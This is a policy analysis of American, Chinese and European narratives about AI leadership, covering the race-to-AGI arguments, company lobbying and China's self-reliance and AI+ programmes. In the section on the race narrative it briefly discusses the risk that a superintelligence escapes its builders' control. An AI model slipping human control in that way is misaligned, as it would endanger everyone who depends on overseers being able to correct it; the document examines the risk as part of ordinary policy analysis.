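# Chinese and Western Narratives of AI Innovation and the Assessment of Frontier AI Progress

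## National stories about AI innovation: background and terms

The United States, China and the European Union each have an official account of how strong they are in artificial intelligence (AI), who their rivals are, and what the technology is for. American officials mostly describe a contest for leadership, Chinese officials a programme of national development, and European officials a search for a safe and independent path. Governments use these accounts to justify budgets, export bans and laws, and investors use them to guess which companies will succeed, so it matters how well the accounts fit the evidence on who builds the best systems.

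In spring 2026 that evidence seemed to conflict. In mid-April, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". On 1 May CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, put the best Chinese model it had evaluated about eight months behind the leading American ones. Both judgements were based on real tests, so people could cite Stanford to argue that America was losing its lead or CAISI to argue that the lead was holding.

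On 20 July 2017, China's government published a national AI plan that aimed for world leadership by 2030. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of the following month. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, shortly before American technology shares briefly lost more than a trillion dollars in value. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

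### Models, compute and stories

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. The standard rises as the leading models improve, so a country's models can get better every year without ever reaching the frontier. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led with a score of 1,322 on the Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing models. By March 2026, all eight companies that Stanford HAI charted had a model above that score, including Meta and the French company Mistral AI, which were by then well behind the leaders.

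An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model in the American evaluation, is open-weight, so CAISI could run it on cloud servers it chose. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers use the model only through a website or a software connection. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The 2022 export controls were meant to limit China's compute.

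*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and people who share a definition still disagree about what would follow. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from each of three camps: researchers who expect a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, "accelerationists" who want to remove all restraints on the technology, and critics who regard both visions as a distraction from present harms such as surveillance and exploited labour. This disagreement affects how much a national lead matters. An eight-month lead is significant if AGI is near and its first owner gains lasting power, but it may matter less than how widely a country uses ordinary AI if AGI is distant or its benefits spread quickly to everyone.

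*Framing* means presenting facts so that one interpretation comes to mind first. For example, a journalist covering CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro could truthfully report that it is the most capable Chinese model the centre has tested, that it trails the American frontier by eight months, or that it costs less to run than a comparable American model on most of the tests where CAISI compared costs. Each headline would leave a different impression of China.

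A *national narrative* is a widely repeated story about where a country stands in AI, why, and what it should do next. It may be true or false. Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, break such stories into a setting, protagonists and a plot. The setting is the world of the story, which may be confrontational, competitive or cooperative. The protagonists are the countries, with the motives the storyteller gives them. The plot is what a country wants from AI and how it plans to get it. They describe official American narratives as stressing global supremacy, Chinese ones economic development, and European ones strategic autonomy and "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology Europe depends on. They add that people inside each country contest these stories, and that governments watch one another and write their strategies partly in response.

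### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars who study national technology policy often use a broader concept, the *sociotechnical imaginary*, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. Their paper *Containing the Atom* compares how the United States and South Korea tied nuclear power to ideas about the nation. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and needed "containment". The South Korean state imported the technology under the idea of "atoms for development" and built it into its own science and politics. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions help explain why the two countries responded so differently to the same shocks, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

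Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is thus a picture of a good future that many people share, that ministries and companies have built into their routines, and that leaders express in speeches, laws and budgets. According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when others adopt it and people start working to make it real. Companies, professions and campaign groups can have imaginaries too.

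The concept overlaps with framing and narrative. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames and less tied to a single issue, and as more concerned with the future than grand national histories are. According to Lambach and his co-authors, a narrative turns a shared imaginary into a story that a large audience can follow. For example, "AI will make the nation strong" belongs to an imaginary, while "Our rival is two years ahead, so we must double the research budget" is a narrative that contains a checkable factual claim.

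### What four governments wrote

The most direct application of the concept to national AI policy is *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), by two researchers in Germany. They collected 14 documents, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. They looked for texts that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained at least some policy measures, but made an exception for one American text from June 2021, after the change of president. The documents vary in kind and include China's 2017 plan, a summary of an American defence strategy, and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at the Collège de France. Bareis and Katzenbach read them all closely without sorting them by country, grouped the recurring themes into a few rhetorical building blocks, and then examined how these fitted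 together.

Bareis and Katzenbach found nearly the same story in all four countries. It begins by presenting AI as a revolution that nobody can stop. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, placed AI in a line of American achievements that ran from oil to medicine, and Macron told his audience that the revolution was already under way. The story then presents AI as necessary too, because countries are competing over it. The Chinese government called AI "a new focus of international competition", and the German government warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The story ends with an uncertain future, full of hopes and dangers, in which the country needs leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach note that this ending fits badly with the beginning, because if AI is a force of history, it is hard to see what a president could still steer.

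The futures the governments promised were much less alike. The German strategy focused on ethical principles and on AI in manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany". Macron proposed a humanist project whose priorities included early disease detection and zero-emission transport. The Trump administration wrote about American workers and free markets and promised to remove barriers to innovation. The Chinese documents described an "intelligent" society in which AI raises living standards, predicts trouble and helps the state keep order. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reduces these differences to a Western tendency to treat AI as a risk and a Chinese tendency to treat it as a national mission. This description fits the EU and China fairly well, but not the US government in 2018.

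Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that the strategies help to create the futures they describe. A public promise attracts money, the money pays for laboratories and agencies, and the politicians who made the promise come under pressure to deliver, until changing course becomes difficult. They call this lock-in. The argument is plausible, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for the shared story. They took the mechanism from earlier sociology of technology and did not trace any particular promise through to a budget and a result. The documents they studied all predate ChatGPT.

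Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, used language-processing software to count words in 16 American policy documents, four national Chinese ones and a set of Chinese local plans. The Chinese texts focused on innovation and applications of technology and barely mentioned the United States. Only one of the four national documents named it, eight times, mostly in passing and in connection with technical standards. The full report of the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named China 205 times. That report is far longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast. As a share of all words, it mentions China about three times as often as the Chinese document mentions the United States.

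This can be consistent with the finding that competition runs through every country's strategy, since the 2017 plan refers to "the world's major developed countries" without naming any. Lambach and his co-authors ran into the same difficulty and had to code vague references, such as "competitors", as well as explicit ones. Scholars differ more sharply on what China wants AI for. Bareis and Katzenbach emphasize social order and monitoring, while Hine and Floridi emphasize development. The 2017 plan contains passages that support either emphasis, so even careful scholars have to choose which to present first.

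### Three meanings of innovation and one stereotype

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "innovation", which covers at least three activities. *Invention* is doing something for the first time, such as devising a new way to train a model. *Improvement* is making an existing thing better, cheaper or more reliable. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy, as when hospitals and factories adopt it. A country can excel at one of these and lag in another. Citing the same AI Index, Fortune (2026) reported that China led the world in AI patents, publications and industrial robot installations, while the top-ranked model was American. Patent counts, however, are a weak measure of how important the inventions are.

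The American narrative gives most weight to invention at the frontier. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticises Western leaders for this emphasis in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), arguing that power will come from using AI throughout the economy and that China may already be years ahead in doing so. Chinese policy documents use *chuangxin*, the ordinary word for innovation, alongside plans for "application scenarios", so improvement and diffusion also count as innovation. In Hine and Floridi's sample, local plans emphasised application even more than national ones. German policy has focused on improving the country's existing industries. In *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion*, however, Herbertson, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame Europe's economic stagnation on its failure to lead in "first mover innovation", the creation of breakthrough technologies, which they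 credit to the United States "and, increasingly, China".

Popular debate reduces all this to a slogan, commonly worded as "The US innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates". In *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Merli (2025) attributes the line to Europe's critics and answers it with European successes such as the BioNTech vaccine and the music service Spotify. These examples are weak evidence about AI. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists the usual reasons for regarding China as a "culture of copycats": protected markets, a political system that rewards loyalty over inventiveness, weak protection of intellectual property, and state planning in place of entrepreneurs.

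The slogan is more useful as a hypothesis than as a description, because each part implies something that evidence could contradict. If America invents, important new methods should appear first in American laboratories and reach other countries later. If China copies, Chinese developers should depend on foreign models and ideas and contribute few that foreigners adopt. The claim about Europe is the least clear. Nobody doubts that the EU regulates AI, but the slogan also suggests that regulation explains why Europe has so few frontier models.

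The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* argues that the EU's AI Act can hardly explain much of Europe's lag, because many of its provisions have yet to take effect. The Fund drew its wider conclusions from a study tour that took three American state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. The tour provides limited evidence about Europe as a whole, but the argument about timing does not depend on it. Older European laws, or the expectation of new ones, could also have contributed to the lag. American states have passed AI laws too, and when the lawmakers left for Europe, the White House was about to issue an executive order to override some of them.

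## The United States: AI as a race with China

The American story of a race with China began as a reaction to the plan that the Chinese government published in July 2017. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the plan called for China to catch up in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, summarised the plan at a Washington conference that November. He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

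This was stronger than the plan, and others soon strengthened it further. Schmidt's own forecast, in CNAS's transcript *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), was cautious. He expected the American lead to last about five years and thought the two countries might then be level. The title of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents the Chinese timetable as Schmidt's prediction. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), published a month after the speech, gives 2025 as the date for Chinese world leadership, five years earlier than the plan does.

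Schmidt wanted the plan to have the effect of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the US government to create NASA. He said he did not care whether fear or a wish to lead produced the national effort. But he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it inaccurate to define AI as a weapon.

He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security specialists that reported to Congress and the president in 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The commission's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, and that advances in AI confer "significant first-mover advantages". But it did not describe a finish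 line for the race for AI supremacy, which it said "is not like the space race to the moon".

They wanted the government to raise its non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, keep American chip technology at least two generations ahead of China's, and attract more skilled immigrants. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

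### The race to AGI

A more dramatic version gained ground in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three beliefs that spread under President Biden: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The article comes from one side of the argument, as its author based much of it on a paper written with three critics of the race narrative, one of whom calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, financed two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

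Two essays from 2024 brought the argument to a wider public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who soon afterwards founded an investment fund, wrote *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning from these essays and similar texts. Its central concept is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. The argument needs five premises:

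1. Developers can build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, within a few years. Some forecasts put it between 2026 and 2029.
2. AI will take over most of the research that improves AI, so that even a small lead feeds on itself.
3. The leader can turn that lead into military power, for example through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's weapons, vast drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
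4. The people who build the system can keep it under control.
5. The leader will use its advantage before a rival catches up, whether by force, by threat or in a bargain.

The second premise matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, the rival has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability. If automated research then cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay leaves the rival with one sixty-fourth. Aschenbrenner therefore thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

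In this version, a country wins by reaching that position first and then making it permanent. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it could see that it had lost. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread. Amodei proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer the economic benefits to countries that accepted its terms. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, in which the democracies' advantage would last. Neither man was sure of success, and both treated China as a serious contender.

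Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that a lead would grow in this way. The two American law professors expect shortages of chips, factories and electricity to slow even an AI that improves itself, which would give a rival time to start the same process. They also argue that knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but attribute them to factories and practical know-how, which rivals cannot copy as easily as software.

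Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who spent 35 years in the technology business in China, objects in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because four years would be more than enough if the second premise is right.

The fifth premise is harder to defend. Arbel and Tokson point out that a country could make a temporary lead permanent only if it conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatened it with annihilation. They add that many Chinese nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them. Aschenbrenner's deal would avoid a war only if Chinese leaders believed in the American lead and chose to negotiate. He acknowledged that they might try sabotage or a last military strike.

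### The race for users

Several officials in President Trump's second administration dropped the idea that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, judged the race by market share and wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Transformer quotes both men.

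The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the official statement of this version. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan proposes exporting complete packages of hardware, models and applications to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, arguing that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. It also calls for leading open-weight models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards in business and research.

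This reasoning holds only if a ministry that builds its services on one country's chips and software finds it costly to switch, and if that dependence gives the supplier influence over technical standards or over the ministry itself. In that case, early sales matter more than the best test score. Success would be measured by the share of the world's AI that runs on American chips or American models, and a country could lose its lead from one year to the next.

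Arbel and Tokson see little to stop customers from switching between AI products. These products have few network effects, meaning a model does not become much more valuable to each user as others adopt it, and people leave when they find something cheaper or more convenient. This objection is stronger for models than for chips, because a company can change its chatbot in an afternoon, while a data centre full of one maker's processors represents years of investment. Graylin accepts that adoption will decide much of the competition but describes the competition as an endless game in which several countries can do well.

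The two versions lead to opposite advice about selling chips to China. If AGI is close and the first country to build it wins everything, every advanced chip sold to China is a risk. If the prize is market share, refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. The White House plan included both ideas, promising exports to allies and stricter chip controls against adversaries. It also compared the AI race to the space race, a comparison that Schmidt's commission had rejected. A contest for customers has no clear finish like the Moon landing.

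Politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will fall behind "everywhere". Republican Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation and without "European style regulations". In 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered AI into more military systems, arguing that "speed wins". He judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

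By spring 2026, however, Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. Bessent had recently said that the real threat to AI safety was any nation other than the United States setting the global standard.

### Why America is supposed to lead

People who tell either version of the story usually attribute America's lead so far to private investors who take risks, gifted people who move to the United States, researchers who work and publish freely, and regulators who stay out of the way. Americans have given these causes different weight at different times.

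In 2017, Schmidt welcomed the surge of private investment in AI but spent more time on immigration and public research. He criticised President Trump's proposed cuts to science budgets and said of talented Iranian computer scientists that it was "crazy not to let these people in". In 2021, Schmidt and Work feared that only a few large companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs. They expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy". The White House's 2025 plan began with removing "red tape". None of its headings mentions immigration, though two concern training American workers. The plan kept a role for public research, but it made government's main task to create conditions in which private companies could innovate.

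The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a good example of how free inquiry helps Americans invent. Google researchers invented it and published it in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. But Chinese researchers could read the same paper, so openness also helps others catch up.

The case for light regulation is weaker. According to Graylin, China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, and it still produces models that compete with American ones. Strict rules may slow an industry, but they evidently do not prevent it from building good models. Neither Schmidt's commission, in its summary and covering letter, nor the White House, in its introduction, tried to separate the four causes by comparing countries. This makes it easy for each to credit America's success to whichever cause supports the policy it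 proposes.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how this explanation and the race story reached lawmakers. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines in the 15 hours of testimony and grouped them by the view of AI they expressed.

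The three dominant ideas were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI carries American values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia, described regulation as state-driven in China, rights-driven in Europe and market-driven in the United States, and warned senators against the Chinese approach. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, asked them to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

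Leach concludes that companies introduced these ideas and senators took them up. The quotations support this for the benefits of AI. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said that current systems could not do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The quotations do not support Leach's conclusion for AI nationalism, because Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Senators may well have already had the idea, since Schmidt's commission had reported two years earlier.

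The study has other limits. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study lists only eight of the 21 as solely from that industry and another five as having mixed or former ties to it. Leach also chose representative quotations without counting how often each idea came up. The study therefore gives good evidence that the race story appeared in the hearings, but weaker evidence about where senators got it.

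### How companies use the story

The clearest case is OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan, a 15-page submission to the White House in March 2025 that used competition with China to justify a long list of requests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, noting that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It also asked for government guarantees and tax credits for data centres, faster federal approval of AI products, and funding for custom models trained on secret government data. Abroad, it wanted the government to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, and to help American companies sell to as many countries as possible, which it called "winning diffusion".

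OpenAI's request on copyright went furthest. It wanted fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent, to cover the training of AI models. It argued that Chinese developers would use the material whatever the law said, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI did not estimate how much worse its models would become without fair use, or how much it would cost to pay for the material. It also cited 781 bills in its case against state laws. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the bills were proposals, most of which had yet to become law, and they covered anything related to AI.

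Other organisations made similar requests. Just Security found that submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups converged on energy, export controls and a federal override of state AI laws. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes the technology companies' submissions as a mix of sensible ideas and long lists of laws and liabilities the companies hoped to escape.

American technology companies and investors were citing competition with China to influence policy before the action plan. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds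 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. Transformer, which collected these examples, acknowledges that some people who describe AI as a race with China believe it is one.

A more serious allegation is that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used the claim to seek billions in public money for OpenAI. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributes this account to a New Yorker report. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". If the report is right, Altman was using the race story to seek money before most people in Washington had heard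 it.

Companies draw different conclusions from the idea of a race with China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has called for tighter chip controls so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which would like to sell to those developers, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company's position suits its business. This does not prove that either is insincere, but it does mean that appealing to the race settles very little about what the government should do.

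### The case for the race narrative

A company can profit from a true claim. Its motive is a good reason to check the claim, but only evidence about China and AI can show whether the claim is false. When The Hill asked outside observers about the action plan in July 2025, they generally thought that the administration had not exaggerated the intensity of the race or the importance of winning it. One observer it quoted, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called the contest "an AI arms race".

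The rivalry is hard to deny. China has published targets for world leadership in AI, and its companies build models that American developers treat as competition. Even the critics accept this. Graylin says the competition and the risks are real, while Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead worth having and protecting.

The race also has real military stakes. Schmidt's commission argued that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without AI of their own. Events have since supported part of this argument. Arbel and Tokson note that both Russia and Ukraine have used drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But armies need time to test and approve AI before they use it. According to reports that Graylin cites, American planners prepared recent operations against Iran with an AI model that was 20 months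 old, because approval took so long. In that case, quicker approval would have helped the military more than a wider American lead over China.

Supporters of the AGI version also have an argument that does not require certainty. If there is even a modest chance that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others, they can regard a large effort to be first as insurance. The weakness of this argument is the fourth premise, that the winner can control what it has built. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect humanity to lose control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Racing to prevent a Chinese victory could therefore increase another catastrophic risk, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater.

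These arguments show that the United States has a capable rival and good reasons to want strong AI. The race narrative adds the claim that there is a single prize that only one country can win. It also assumes that China is competing for that prize, although Chinese plans mostly describe AI as a tool for economic development.

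## China: catching up, self-reliance and putting AI to use

The Chinese government's narrative about AI begins with an admission that the country was behind. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in its 2017 plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017) that China was "lacking major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and several other fields, and that it had far too few leading specialists. The council also ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents and called it a leader in speech and image recognition.

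For each of the plan's three deadlines, the State Council set targets for both the size of the industry and the level of technology.

| Date | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
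| 2030 | World-leading, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Most of the reasons the plan gave were domestic. The economy needed a new source of growth, the population was ageing, and the government wanted better medical care and schools as well as earlier warning of threats to social stability. Companies would choose the technical routes, while the state planned, funded and regulated. The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence and hoped to build a "first-mover advantage", a phrase Schmidt's commission used in its own warning four years later.

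### Chokepoints and self-reliance

American export controls made China's weakness in chips a much more urgent problem. A *chokepoint* is a product that a country cannot make for itself and that a foreign government can stop it from buying. The most important chokepoints for AI are advanced chips and the machines that print them. In Chinese policy, self-reliance means being able to do without such imports.

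In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its report with President Xi Jinping's message that China should remain self-reliant and be "strongly oriented toward applications" (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). Xi also called for new laws and for monitoring AI's risks.

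Both halves of that message appear in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which sets priorities up to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other fields where China depends on other countries. It also promises to develop high-performance AI chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialist comments, that officials drafted the previous plan before the main American controls. He finds the new one much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks.

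The government pursues self-reliance largely through prices. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, also writing in the DigiChina forum, says the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent advantage when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. A company that wants public contracts therefore has a commercial reason to make its models run on Chinese hardware, even if no official orders it to.

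Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the same forum, sees a strong resemblance between China's AI plans and the White House's. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open models. Chinese planners also use military language, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". The Chinese narrative is therefore not purely domestic, even though Chinese documents rarely mention America. Chorzempa finds that the largest difference is the role of the state. Washington mostly promises to remove obstacles, while Beijing organises chip development, computing networks and a national market for data.

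### The AI+ Initiative

A directive of August 2025 sets out most fully the second half of Xi's message, about applications. In it, the State Council (2025) ordered ministries and local governments to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It named the programme "AI+", after an earlier "Internet+" policy.

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". Outsiders will struggle to check these targets because the State Council did not specify whether it was counting people, companies or machines.

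Much of the directive tells officials to encourage everyday uses of AI in crop breeding, farm drones, factory supply chains, medical diagnosis, housekeeping and care for the elderly. Research on the models gets one short paragraph, on basic theory, new designs and cheaper training. The State Council explained this emphasis by listing what it considers China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to apply the technology. It presented AI abroad as an "international public good" and promised to help developing countries build their own capacity.

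The 15th Five-Year Plan extends the programme. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. One reason is economic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the government hopes widespread use of AI will help the country move away from growth based on low-cost exports. If so, the government can count AI policy as a success when factories and hospitals become more productive, even if an American company still has the best model.

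### Why Chinese critics want more original innovation

China's goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation requires more than adoption. The government also wants *original innovation* (*yuanshi chuangxin*), meaning breakthroughs that begin in China rather than improvements on foreign work. Chinese writers often call this going "from zero to one", as opposed to "from one to ten", which means developing and applying someone else's invention.

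The State Council made improving this ability an aim in 2017, and nine years later the 15th Five-Year Plan still gave it a chapter of its own. The government now promises to expand funding for disruptive research, spend a larger share of the research budget on basic science, support young scientists for longer, and create an environment that "tolerates failure". It will also look for ways to fund "non-consensus" projects, which reviewers disagree about. These remedies suggest that officials blame cautious funding for part of the problem. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to another part of the problem in the DigiChina forum. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and companies there often fail to turn them into products.

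Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, offered a more cultural explanation in a July 2024 interview, six months before his company became famous abroad. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of that interview. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Liang had given only two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to a branch of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr.

The interviewer asked Liang about the common belief that Americans excel at invention and Chinese companies at applications. He replied that for more than thirty years Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from the West and had made money by using it. He said this had made sense while the country was poorer, but had become a habit. People often said China was one or two years behind the United States, but Liang said "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation",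 and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

Liang thought that China had enough money for innovation but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He offered his own company, DeepSeek, as evidence that this could change. DeepSeek had published a new model design that greatly reduced the memory needed. The idea came from a young researcher, and the company spent months making it work. Nobody on the team behind the model had returned from abroad. Liang said that the work was quite ordinary by the standards of American innovation, and that Americans were surprised mainly because a Chinese company was contributing.

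Elsewhere in the interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making about four times as much in total for the same result. So even in Liang's account, confidence would not have closed the gap without better engineering and access to chips. He was also describing a national failing that his own company claimed to be correcting, a message that could help it recruit ambitious researchers.

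Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also believes that China lacks confidence, but he blames an American narrative. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interview in which he argues that Americans present big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome. As a result, he says, companies elsewhere invest less, international money flows to the United States, and the gap really does widen. Zhu wants China to develop its own account of the technology along with its own methods. This is a plausible description of how investors behave, but he does not estimate how much the narrative matters compared with the actual shortage of chips. He also favours research that uses less data and computing power, so he would benefit if more people doubted the American approach.

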